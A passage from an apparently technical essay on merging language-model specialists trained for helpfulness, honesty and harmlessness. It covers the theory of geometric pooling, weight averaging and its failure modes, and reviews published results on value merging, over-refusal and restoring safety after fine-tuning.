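$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

DPO relies on the exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the normalising constant. To see why this is the best model, take logarithms, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward leaves

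$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*].$$

The first term is the same for every model. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

Now suppose that each specialist $\pi_i$ is optimal for its own reward $r_i$, and that all of them share the same reference model and the same $\beta$. Raise each specialist's probability to the power of its weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to one, and multiply:

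$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_i w_i r_i(y)\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards, so the normalised weighted geometric mean of the specialists is exactly that optimum. Finding it requires neither the rewards nor further training. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive the result for a wider family of penalties in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*.

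In theory, a model pooled in this way is a coherent compromise. It maximises the same weighted sum of rewards on every prompt, so the relative weight of helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't change between situations. No other model that stays as close to the reference can score higher on one reward without scoring lower on another. But this treats the rewards as accurate. If the harmlessness reward overstates the danger of questions about shoplifting, the pooled model will too.

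The shared $\beta$ also matters, because with different penalties the exponent becomes $\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta_i$, so halving a specialist's penalty doubles the effective weight on its reward. If a developer trains one specialist for helpfulness at $\beta=0.1$ and another for harmlessness at $\beta=0.2$, then pools the two equally, the result is the optimum for weights of two-thirds on helpfulness and one-third on harmlessness.

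### Three replies to the shop owner

Suppose the shop owner's question has only three possible replies, and the reference model gives each a third of the time. The rewards below are invented, and $\beta$ is 0.25.

| Reply | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2 | 0 | 88% | 0.03% | 44% | 11% |
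| Partial answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 79% |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 0.03% | 88% | 44% | 11% |

Averaging the probabilities amounts to tossing a coin to decide which specialist answers. The partial answer stays at 12%, because that is how often each specialist gives it. The geometric mean raises it to 79%, because multiplying the probabilities favours replies that have a reasonable probability under both specialists. Each specialist scores the partial answer only half a point below its own top answer, but scores the other's top answer two points below.

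Tossing a coin to choose between two fully trained specialists earns an expected reward of 1.06 on each value. The untrained reference model earns 1.17 on each, so it Pareto-dominates the coin toss. The geometric mean earns 1.39 on each.

Geometric pooling doesn't favour a partial answer just because it is a compromise. If the partial answer were worth only 0.8 on each value, its average reward would be lower than the average of 1 for a full answer or a refusal. The pooled model would then give the partial answer 18% of the time, and a full answer or a refusal 41% of the time each. That is the right result for someone who accepts the weighted sum.

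The formula also helps explain the outer step size. Adding both specialists' changes in log-probabilities at full strength gives the optimum for the sum of the rewards instead of their average, which is the same as halving $\beta$. The partial answer then rises to 96%. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this relation with a single specialist. Blending the specialist's log-probabilities with the reference model's in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ imitates a specialist trained with penalty $\beta/\lambda$, as the algebra in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) also shows. Averaging a specialist equally with a model that learned nothing is therefore like training it with twice the penalty, which is the dilution problem in terms of replies.

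Pooling depends on the specialists' small probabilities. The full answer ends up at 11% because the harmlessness specialist gives it 0.03% of the time rather than 0.003%, but a model gets little training on replies it almost never gives. Shi and colleagues bound the loss caused by errors in the specialists' log-probabilities. Their bound depends on the largest error in any specialist and grows exponentially with the specialists' distance from the reference model.

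Without any reference penalty, the method fails. Each specialist would give only its favourite reply, so its probabilities would contain no information about how good the other replies are. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two specialists that have opposite favourites and two further replies, one of which is moderately good for both rewards. No rule based only on the specialists can identify that reply. The reference penalty was meant to stop over-optimisation, but it also preserves the information needed to find a compromise.

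### Pooling one token at a time

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities, so averaging logits is the same as taking a geometric mean of probabilities.

Shi and colleagues build multi-objective decoding on this. They run all the specialists side by side, take the weighted average of their logits at each step, and choose the token with the highest result. The specialists must split text into the same tokens, but they can differ in size and architecture. Every specialist has to run for every reply, so this method takes more compute than a merged model, which needs no more than one specialist does.

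Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of Llama 2 7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With the three objectives weighted equally, multi-objective decoding earned 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the models' parameters. When balancing harmlessness and humour, though, it did worse than a model trained on both rewards together. That shouldn't happen if the specialists are optimal and the pooling is exact, so at least one of those assumptions failed. Shi and colleagues couldn't measure how far the pooled model had moved from the reference model. They offer sample replies as evidence that it hadn't moved far, but some of the extra reward may have come from moving further, which the training objective penalises.

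One source of error is that the formula pools whole replies, while the method pools tokens. Suppose both specialists start every reply with one of two openings, using each half the time. After the first opening, both always give the same advice on what staff should watch for. After the second, the helpfulness specialist gives a full answer 99% of the time and otherwise refuses, while the harmlessness specialist refuses 99% of the time and otherwise gives a full answer. Token-by-token pooling still uses each opening half the time, so a quarter of its replies are full answers and a quarter are refusals. Pooling whole replies would use the first opening 83% of the time, because it takes into account the specialists' disagreement after the second. Token-by-token pooling can't take later tokens into account when choosing the opening. Shi and colleagues list this among their method's limitations,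 and *Decoding-time Realignment* likewise calls its token-level rule an approximation.

### When averaging weights averages logits

Let $h(\theta)$ be the logits that a model with weights $\theta$ produces for some text. If the specialists stay close enough to the starting model, each logit changes almost linearly with the weights:

$$h(\theta_0+\tau)\approx h(\theta_0)+G\tau,$$

where $G$ holds the slopes of the logits at $\theta_0$. With coefficients that sum to one, the merged model's logits are then approximately $h(\theta_0)+\sum_i w_iG\tau_i$, which is the weighted average of the specialists' logits. To this approximation, a merged model behaves like multi-objective decoding at the cost of running one model.

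It may seem odd that the average can be exact here when the quadratic examples made it depend on equal curvatures. In fact the two results agree. If the logits are exactly linear in the weights and specialist $i$ is optimal at $\theta_i$, the gradient of its loss (the objective $J_i$ with its sign reversed) is

$$\beta\,F(\theta)\,(\theta-\theta_i).$$

The matrix $F(\theta)$ depends on the current model and the prompts but not on the reward, because reinforcement learning scores replies that the current model writes, whichever reward is used. Unlike the losses in the quadratic theory, which each had their own curvature matrix $H_i$, these losses share one, so their weighted gradients cancel at the weighted average. If the specialists train on different prompts, their matrices differ and the earlier shortfall can return. This is a stronger reason than the regression analogy for training both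 specialists on the same prompts.

Real logits are not linear in the weights. Suppose a logit is the product of two weights, $uv$, and the model starts at $(1,1)$. If one specialist moves to $(1.1,1)$ and the other to $(1,1.1)$, both have a logit of 1.1 and the averaged model has a logit of 1.1025, which is close. If they move to $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, both have a logit of 3 but the averaged model has a logit of 4. The error grows with the square of the distance between the specialists. Song and Zheng give a bound of the same form for the loss. The merged model's loss exceeds the specialists' average loss by at most $\frac L8\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$, where $L$ is the largest curvature.

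A worse failure is that averaging can destroy behaviour that both models share. In the same toy logit, models at $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ both have a logit of 4, but their average, $(0,0)$, has a logit of 0. Shi and colleagues point out that this can happen in the attention layers of a language model, where reversing the sign of two matrices together leaves their product unchanged. Fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to flip those signs.

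Averaging weights is exactly the same as averaging logits when the specialists differ only in a linear final layer. In general, the two aren't guaranteed to match. Shi and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, for some rewards and networks no mixture of the specialists' weights reaches the joint optimum. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

They also tried an extreme mixture, with a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, to make a deliberately harmful model. Multi-objective decoding still produced fluent sentences, but the model with merged weights repeated a single word. This mixture lies well outside the range between the two specialists, so the linear approximation is unlikely to hold there.

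### Linear mode connectivity and the shared start

To check whether two models can be averaged, researchers usually measure the loss at points along the straight line between their weights. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) defines the loss barrier between two models with about equal losses as the highest loss on that line minus the average loss at its two ends. If there is no barrier, the models are linearly mode connected.

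*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) tests when this property appears. The method is to copy a network, train the two copies with the data in different random orders, and measure the error along the straight line between their final weights. When the copies separated at the start of training, only the smallest digit-recognition network had the property. Other networks had it if the copies shared an early stretch of training. This may explain why McMahan and colleagues could average small digit networks that shared only their initial random weights, a result that wouldn't carry over to larger ones. Value specialists start from the same pretrained language model, so they share far more than random initial weights.

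Models trained from different starting weights can sometimes be matched before averaging. Crisostomi describes methods that reorder one network's hidden units to match the other's. Even then, the averaged network's internal activations can have the wrong mean and spread, and correcting these improves the network considerably. Rame and colleagues judged that such matching had been moderately successful so far.

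Rame and colleagues extend linear mode connectivity to several rewards. Their condition is that, on every reward, the merged model scores at least the weighted average of the specialists' scores:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i w_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i w_iR_k(\theta_i).$$

They found that it held for LLaMA-7B specialists trained by reinforcement learning on pairs of rewards for summaries, answers to technical questions and assistant replies. The assistant rewards came from different models that all scored whether an answer was adequate, so those specialists probably differed much less than a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist would.

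The condition rules out a collapse between the specialists, but the quadratic examples showed that it still allows a poor compromise. In the three-reply example, a merged model would satisfy the condition just by matching the coin toss, and even the untrained reference model does better than that.

### Merging collapse

*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) examines merges that fail. The team fine-tuned eight language models, ranging from T5-Base to the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on each of eight standard language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. For each base model, they merged all eight specialists with five methods. They also made 25 random groups of eight from a public collection of fine-tuned Mistral-7B models and merged each group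 with three methods. They measured merging loss, the percentage of a specialist's score that the merged model loses on that specialist's task.

Plain averaging lost between 14% and 29% on average, depending on the base model. The loss varied widely across tasks. In the merged 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 97.1% to 95.1% on review sentiment and from 84.5% to 12.7% on identifying what pronouns refer to. The pronoun test has only two possible answers, so a model that had forgotten the task would score near 50%. The merged model scored far lower, so it seems to have been systematically giving the opposite answer.

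In a statistical test of the losses, the task had a highly significant effect ($p\approx10^{-36}$) and the merging method had no detectable effect ($p=0.575$). Cao and colleagues conclude that some combinations of tasks fail whatever the method. This seems right for the worst tasks, but the choice of method still matters. One of the five methods, DARE, which randomly drops part of each task vector and enlarges the rest, lost about three times as much as plain averaging on both Llama models.

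They then looked for a warning sign across all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists. Four of their measures compared task vectors, for instance by the angle between them or by the share of weights that training had moved in opposite directions. A fifth compared hidden representations, the internal numbers from which a model computes its logits. For this they ran both specialists on the same 40 inputs, five from each task, and measured the distance between their last-layer representations.

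None of the four weight-based measures correlated significantly with merging loss under any method. For plain averaging, their $p$-values ranged from 0.098 to 0.460, compared with 0.001 for the measure based on hidden representations. That measure's correlation was also significant for every other method except DARE. The $p$-values measure how unlikely each correlation would be by chance, not how strong it is. Each specialist also appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 28 independent pairs would provide.

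In a follow-up with one of the Mistral groups, Cao and colleagues replaced the least compatible task with others whose representations were closer to the rest. The worst merging loss fell from 70.8% to 17.8% in one new group and 19.1% in another. This is encouraging but not decisive, because the replaced task had also been the worst performer. Replacing it with a random task might also have helped, and they don't report trying that.

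Their theory rests on a geometric fact. If two specialists' representations are a distance $\Delta$ apart, no merged model's representation can be closer than $\Delta/2$ to both, so its squared distance from at least one of them is at least $\Delta^2/4$. They also argue that some weighted average comes within a known multiple of this limit, but the argument assumes that averaging the weights also averages the hidden representations. They derive this assumption from linear mode connectivity, which concerns only the loss and doesn't imply it.

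Distance between representations has a different meaning for value specialists. Each input in these experiments belongs to one task, so any movement away from that task's specialist is potential damage. The shop owner's question is relevant to both value specialists, and if they share a final layer, a representation halfway between theirs gives exactly the average of their logits. On a borderline prompt, a large distance between the specialists' representations may reflect the disagreement that the merge is supposed to settle. A large distance would be more worrying on ordinary prompts, where both specialists should reply in the same way, and a developer can measure it before merging.

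### Longer training and more specialists

If averaging works best when specialists stay close together, training them for longer could make the merged model worse. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports this effect. Image classifiers trained for 2,048 steps averaged 90.0% accuracy on their own tasks, against 88.4% after 256 steps. But when merged with task arithmetic, the less-trained classifiers gave about 3 percentage points higher accuracy than the longer-trained ones. The effect was larger for language tasks. It held for T5 models from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, with merged accuracy peaking at an intermediate amount of training. The worst-case bound for one round of averaging doesn't predict this, but it assumes convex losses.

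*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the gains from adding specialists fall off roughly as $1/k$ in the number of specialists $k$, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. The loss approaches a floor that is lower for larger models.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, find that performance plateaus at around four to six specialists. They trained the specialists with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and combined them using two methods that search for good mixtures. With one of these methods, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 11.8% with two specialists to 15.8% with four, and was 15.4% with ten. Accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 64.5% with two to 71.1% with six, and was 69.9% with ten. Adding specialists makes the search harder, which could explain part of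 the plateau.

Their explanation treats the specialists' weights as random variables with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $\rho$ with one another. The variance of an equal-weight average of $n$ specialists is then

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big).$$

With $\rho=0.2$, this is $0.6\sigma^2$ for two specialists, $0.4\sigma^2$ for four and $0.28\sigma^2$ for ten, and it never falls below $0.2\sigma^2$. The formula describes how averaging cancels noise, but it leaves out conflict and dilution, which are more likely to limit a merge of values. Two or three value specialists are too few to reach any of these plateaus, but a developer who trained one specialist for each of 20 safety rules would face severe dilution.

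### Specialists trained by reinforcement learning

Most research on merging uses models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Value specialists are often trained with reinforcement learning instead, and two papers from 2026 disagree about whether this makes them easier or harder to merge.

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, find that specialists are easier to merge when trained with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. They used each method to train Llama 3.1 8B specialists in mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, then merged the specialists in pairs. With plain averaging, the supervised specialists lost an average of 22% of their performance and the reinforcement-learning ones lost 17%. With TIES, a method that resolves sign conflicts before merging, the losses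 were 19% and 7.1%.

Distance probably explains much of the difference. The task vector for mathematics had a length of 6.50 after supervised training and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. If the error grows with the square of the distance, this reduction would make the error roughly 70 times smaller, other things being equal. Supervised training on the model's own correct replies gave a length of 2.36, so learning from its own text accounts for a good part of the reduction. Ren and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning scales each update by how much better or worse a reply was than expected. Once nearly every reply is correct, the updates become small, whereas supervised training keeps changing the weights.

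Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, report the opposite. They merged publicly available models that various teams had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Two 7-billion-parameter models scored 72.5% and 80.1% on a mathematics benchmark, but averaging their weights produced a model that scored only 63.0%, below even the 71.5% of their shared base model. If averaging had only diluted the specialists' training, the merged model would have scored between the base model and the specialists. Two supervised models merged well in the same tests. They scored 71.5% and 45.5% separately, and the merged model scored 71.9%.

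Ren and colleagues' study is better controlled because they trained both kinds of specialist themselves from the same base model. Wu and colleagues used whatever models were available, and they acknowledge that matched pairs are hard to find. Still, a merged model that performs worse than its own base model is a serious failure, and Ren and colleagues' results don't explain it.

The two papers also interpret similar geometry in opposite ways. Wu and colleagues found that the weight changes in their reinforcement-learning models were nearly perpendicular in every layer, which they take as a sign of separate, fragile solutions that averaging disrupts. Ren and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes the changes for different tasks closer to perpendicular, and that this is why they interfere less. Angles between task vectors therefore seem a poor way to predict how well a merge will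 work, which fits what Cao and colleagues found for supervised models.

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, describe a milder problem. They merged three agents trained by reinforcement learning, one for coding, one for using tools and one for remembering long texts. Training had changed only 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, but 46.2% of the tool agent's and 54.3% of the memory agent's. Nearly half of the weights changed in the memory agent were unchanged in the other two, so a plain average would cut those changes to a third of their size. Task arithmetic still produced a merged model with a mean score of 58.3 over twelve tests, slightly above the best single agent's 57.8. Keeping the unshared changes at full strength and averaging only the shared ones raised the mean to 64.8.

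In all three studies, most training tasks had answers that a program could check, so a specialist could reach a point where it had little left to gain. A preference model's score has no such natural ceiling, and updates to a value specialist may not shrink in the same way. If they don't, keeping the specialists close together depends more on the reference penalty. A larger $\beta$ gives weaker specialists, but their average should be closer to the geometric mean, and a larger outer step can restore some of the lost strength.

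## Results of merging helpful, honest and harmless models once

Experiments that merge models trained on preference rewards, where no program can check the answer, go back to at least 2023. That year, Rame and colleagues trained their specialists from an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, using LoRA to reduce compute and reward models that other teams had published. For summaries of Reuters news stories, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the story.

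They then compared mixtures of the two specialists with a set of jointly trained models. They measured hypervolume, the area between a set's Pareto front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging did about as well as joint training, scoring 0.367 against 0.340 on the Reuters summaries and 1.176 against 1.186 on summaries of Reddit posts.

These summaries were at most 32 tokens long. Rame and colleagues print one set, for a story about vigilante mobs hunting supposed vampires in Malawi. Every mixture produces readable English, but four of them, those with 50% to 80% of the second specialist, have the mobs arresting suspected vampires. Neither specialist's summary mentions arrests. One story is little evidence of a pattern, but it shows that a merged model's reply need not fall between its specialists' replies.

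Averaging did worse when the rewards were opposed. In image generation, mixtures of two specialists trained on different aesthetic scores beat joint training. Joint training did better when Rame and colleagues added a third reward for images that are safe to view at work, a reward that tended to be higher for lower-quality images. The same thing happened in image captioning with METEOR, a score that improved at the expense of the others. Rame and colleagues accept that averaging will probably do less well on fully antagonistic rewards, and they attribute this to greater distance between the specialists and to the curvature differences covered earlier. They suggest training on all the rewards jointly first and specialising from there. In a captioning test, adding a jointly trained model to the mixture improved the trade-offs between rewards, so the mixtures of specialists alone had not been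 Pareto-optimal.

The safe-image reward is the closest they came to testing harmlessness. Their assistant experiment used prompts from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, but had no separate rewards for the two values.

### Five specialists and ten datasets

Yang and colleagues ran a much more direct test, published at NeurIPS in 2025. They started from two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and trained every weight with DPO. Of their ten preference datasets, four have labels for helpfulness, two for honesty, one for harmlessness, one for both helpfulness and honesty, and two for both helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo, rather than human annotators, supplied the judgements in eight of the ten.

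They trained one model on each group and merged all five. Only three of the five are value specialists in the strict sense, since the other two had already learned a compromise between two values. They tested twelve existing merging methods, from plain averaging to methods that drop or rescale parts of the task vectors, and their own method, RESM, which reweights the main directions of each task vector. For comparison, they trained single models on a mixture of all the data. They chose the mixture using hand-set ratios, scores from the ArmoRM reward model, or Hummer, which measures how much preference datasets conflict.

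Yang and colleagues' main measure is the normalised gain, which is the average of the percentage changes in honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness from the starting chat model. Honesty is the score on HaluEval-Wild, a test for made-up claims. Harmlessness is the mean of two tests, SALAD-Bench for safety and OR-Bench for over-refusal, both scored so that higher is better. Helpfulness is the mean of eight tests, seven of which cover mathematics, science, general knowledge and coding.

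The eighth is MT-Bench, which rates chat replies out of ten. The published averages show that Yang and colleagues added this rating to the seven percentages without rescaling it, so a one-point gain on MT-Bench would raise the helpfulness average by only 0.125. Their helpfulness score therefore barely reflects how well a model responds to the shop owner who asks about shoplifting. OR-Bench covers that question, but it counts towards harmlessness.

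In the table below, the three test scores are for Llama.

| Model | Honesty | SALAD-Bench | OR-Bench | Gain on Llama | Gain on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chat model | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 | – | – |
| Trained on helpfulness-and-harmlessness data only | 54.50 | 90.27 | 58.86 | 9.68% | −2.35% |
| Best data mixture (Hummer) | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 | 10.16% | 1.53% |
| Plain averaging | 57.78 | 91.72 | 41.48 | 7.39% | 0.04% |
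| Rewarded soups | 57.55 | 90.86 | 50.08 | 9.60% | −0.16% |
| RESM | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 | 14.97% | 3.36% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging can match or beat data mixing. This seems right for the best merging methods, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on how they built their measure.

### Most of the Llama gain is less refusal

RESM's 14.97% gain on Llama is the mean of gains of 1.41% in helpfulness, 8.79% in honesty and 34.72% in harmlessness. Harmlessness supplies more than three-quarters of the total, all of it from OR-Bench, where the score rose from 26.97 to 69.27. The SALAD-Bench score fell from 91.16 to 89.92. The starting Llama model refused many harmless requests, so it had a lot of room to improve on OR-Bench. Most people would call refusing fewer harmless requests a gain in helpfulness, and it came with a small loss of safety.

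If SALAD-Bench were the only measure of harmlessness, the ranking would change. Plain averaging would gain 3.3%, rewarded soups 3.1%, RESM 2.9% and Hummer about 2.4%. These differences are too small to mean much, especially as the published scores have no margins of error. OR-Bench measures something important and should be included, but the ranking depends almost entirely on it.

The same problem affects Yang and colleagues' finding that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. On Llama, the honesty specialist's average harmlessness score fell only because the specialist refused more harmless requests. Its SALAD-Bench score rose from 91.16 to 92.18.

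The data-mixing results also contain an arithmetic error. Yang and colleagues give Hummer a harmlessness average of 73.21 on Llama, but its two test scores average 71.1. The correct figure lowers Hummer's gain to about 9%, which is slightly below that of rewarded soups instead of slightly above. Six of the twelve existing merging methods then beat Hummer on Llama. Three beat it on Mistral, two of them by no more than 0.05 percentage points. Of the existing methods, only TSVM, which RESM builds on, clearly beats Hummer on both models.

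### Plain averaging against its own ingredients

On Llama, the model trained only on helpfulness-and-harmlessness data had a normalised gain of 9.68%, more than the model made by averaging the weights of all five models equally. A likely reason is that averaging diluted its strength on OR-Bench, where it scored 58.86, the other four scored between 21.95 and 42.06, and the averaged model scored 41.48. A developer who cared only about the normalised gain could have trained just this one model.

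That would have been a mistake on Mistral, where the model trained on the same data fell from 62.17 to 50.60 on honesty and had an overall gain of −2.35%. The plain average scored 60.60 on honesty. Merging gave some protection against a specialist that did much worse on one value, which is useful if nobody knows in advance which specialist that will be.

Averaging also met the condition that Rame and colleagues set for a usable merge, with one exception. On Llama, the merged model scored above the mean of its five ingredients on helpfulness, honesty and both safety tests. On Mistral, it did so on every test except OR-Bench. The merged Llama model scored 57.78 on honesty, higher than all five ingredients, including the honesty specialist at 54.67. The specialists' random errors could have partly cancelled out, although the test may just be noisy.

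The plain average was not Pareto-dominated by any other model in the comparison, because none did at least as well on all four measures. Hummer's jointly trained Llama model beat it on helpfulness, SALAD-Bench and OR-Bench, but lost to it on honesty. Without the honesty measure, Hummer's model would dominate the average, so joint training was the better choice for a developer who cared only about helpfulness and harmlessness.

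The Mistral results are arguably better evidence for merging than the Llama ones, even though the gains are much smaller. The starting Mistral model was less safe and refused less than the starting Llama model, scoring 78.07 on SALAD-Bench and 74.68 on OR-Bench. RESM improved safety and reduced over-refusal together, raising these scores to 84.25 and 80.25, while honesty fell by 0.67 points. Plain averaging showed the usual trade-off between the two, raising the SALAD-Bench score to 81.51 but lowering the OR-Bench score to 72.90.

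### Merging a fine-tuned model back into a safer one

Developers also use merging to repair safety, since fine-tuning a chat model even on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe replies to 38.85% of the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, up from 1.22% before fine-tuning. Averaging it with the original model reduced this to 4.06% without lowering its score on the medical task.

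This merge has only one task vector $\tau$, since the other model is the starting point. The result, $\theta_0+\lambda\tau$, is the fine-tuned model with its changes scaled down. Scaling down is a drawback when merging two specialists, because it weakens what each contributes, but this method relies on it. The merge works if the unwanted side effects shrink faster than the new skill does. They did in the medical case, though the evidence for the skill is weak because the score measures how closely replies resemble a doctor's and differed by only 0.05 between the original and fine-tuned models. The merge cut unsafe replies from 14.80% to 6.38% after fine-tuning for reasoning, and from 11.67% to 4.27% after fine-tuning for coding.

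The merging method made a surprising difference. SLERP, which moves between two models along an arc instead of a straight line, still left 24.27% of the medical model's replies unsafe. Farn and colleagues chose each method's coefficient by its score on the medical task, without considering safety, so the coefficients may explain some of the gap between methods.

*BYOL* (2026) describes a similar repair for language skills. The project trained versions of Gemma 3 in Chichewa and Māori, then merged them with Google's instruction-tuned model. The merged models closely matched Google's on bias and toxicity, while the unmerged ones did worse. All three safety tests were in English, so they don't show how the Chichewa model behaves in Chichewa.

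Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, try to avoid diluting the whole model by merging only the layers that fine-tuning seems to have damaged. For each layer, they subtract the weights of the untuned base model from those of the chat model, which gives a matrix $V$ that roughly represents what alignment training changed. They then compare the layer's fine-tuning update $\Delta_f$ with its projection onto $V$:

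$$\rho=\cos\!\Big(\Delta_f,\;\frac{VV^{\top}}{\|V\|}\,\Delta_f\Big).$$

If $\rho$ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, they replace the layer's update with $\alpha\Delta_f+(1-\alpha)\Delta_s$, where $\Delta_s$ is the same layer's update in a safety specialist trained on at most 2,500 examples. Other layers keep their fine-tuned weights. The mixing coefficient can therefore be $\alpha$ in some layers and 1 in others, which slightly relaxes the single-coefficient limit.

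Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics raised its rate of harmful replies on the DirectHarm test from 11.3% to 28.3%. SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers, lowered the rate to 8.8% and kept mathematics accuracy at about 78%. RESTA-Instruct, which merges every layer with the original chat model, lowered it to 13.5% and lost about one point of accuracy. The difference between the two methods can't be credited to selective merging alone, because SafeMERGE also merged with a purpose-built safety specialist.

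The method of choosing layers mattered a great deal. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by the size of the change instead of its angle to $V$, accuracy fell to 42.1% and 17.4% of replies were still harmful. In the studies covered earlier, the angle between two specialists' task vectors predicted poorly whether they would merge well, but the angle to a direction with a known meaning seems to be more informative.

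The main gap in this work is the lack of testing for over-refusal. Djuhera and colleagues picked the safety specialist that gave the fewest harmful replies, but a model that refused everything would score best on that measure. Their main results include tests of knowledge and instruction-following, where scores barely changed, but no test with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Farn and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal either. The omission is serious because Yang and colleagues found that OR-Bench scores changed far more than SALAD-Bench scores.

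### Mixing in the base model

A pretrained model's confidence in its answers usually matches its accuracy fairly well, but alignment training tends to destroy this calibration. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) try to recover it by averaging a chat model with its base model. They measure calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, instruction tuning raised Gemma-3-12B's calibration error from 0.024 to 0.533 and lowered its accuracy from 42.4% to 39.8%.

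A mixture with 40% of the chat model reached 44.3% accuracy with an error of 0.219, beating the chat model on both measures. Hu and colleagues say that such mixtures Pareto-dominate the chat model, but this holds only if instruction following is left out. The same mixture followed only 40.7% of the instructions in a test called IFEval, compared with 77.1% for the chat model.

A mixture with 90% of the chat model kept nearly all of its instruction-following but lost about two-thirds of its safety gain over the base model. The mixture scored 76.2% on IFEval and still reduced the calibration error to 0.430. On ToxiGen, a toxicity test where higher scores are safer, it scored 58.2, compared with 86.4 for the chat model and 43.2 for the base model. The same recipe lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ToxiGen score from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its base model's 60.3.

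Under Rame and colleagues' condition, a mixture like this should score at least 82 for Gemma and 80 for Qwen. So linear mode connectivity can hold for one ability and fail badly for another in the same merge, and a developer who checks only ordinary benchmarks wouldn't notice the failure. The test may exaggerate how sharply the score drops. Gemma's score stays close to 43.2 whenever the chat model makes up half or less of the mixture, which suggests that the score has a floor and doesn't respond smoothly to the weights.

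Hu and colleagues argue that the base model is a "safety floor" because it is already public and no merged model is less safe than it is. Their Qwen results don't quite support this. Every mixture scored below the base model on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points, and most scored slightly higher on a test of hazardous knowledge.

### Does one unsafe ingredient spoil a merge?

Hammoud and colleagues found in their 2024 paper, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", that a misaligned model can compromise a merge with aligned ones. Hu and colleagues' ToxiGen scores are consistent with this. Farn and colleagues' medical model is a clear counterexample. It gave unsafe replies to more than a third of harmful instructions, but merging it in with a weight of roughly one-half produced a model nearly as safe as the original.

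The unsafe model's origin may explain the outcome better than its share of the merge, which clearly isn't the deciding factor. The medical model started as an aligned chat model and probably kept most of the mechanism for refusing, so moving its weights partway back to the originals was enough to make it refuse again. The base models had never had that mechanism. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also used different tests, and refusing a harmful instruction isn't the same skill as avoiding toxic language.

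If this is right, the starting model for the helpfulness specialist matters. A specialist fine-tuned from an aligned chat model might become quite unsafe and still merge well, as the medical model did. One fine-tuned from a raw pretrained model on helpfulness data alone would be more like the base models in Hu and colleagues' experiments. This is another reason to start the specialists from a model that already handles both values.

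### Average scores and exchange rates

None of these studies tests whether a merged model trades one value for another at the same rate across situations. Song and Zheng describe averaging a helpful and a harmless model as a way to pick an operating point on the trade-off between them. Developers pick that point from average scores. RESM's loss of 1.24 points on SALAD-Bench could be spread evenly over every kind of harm or come entirely from questions about weapons, and the average would be the same. Farn and colleagues say their safety classifier gave too little detail to show which kinds of harmful instruction remained a problem.

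It wouldn't be very difficult to test properly whether helpfulness and harm increase in about the same ratio for every topic. A developer could change the mixing coefficient in small steps and record, for each topic, such as shoplifting, medicines or weapons, how many more legitimate questions the model answers and how much more harm its replies allow. The developer would need a common scale for harm, because one bad answer about weapons is worse than one about shoplifting. Agreeing on that scale is probably the hardest part.

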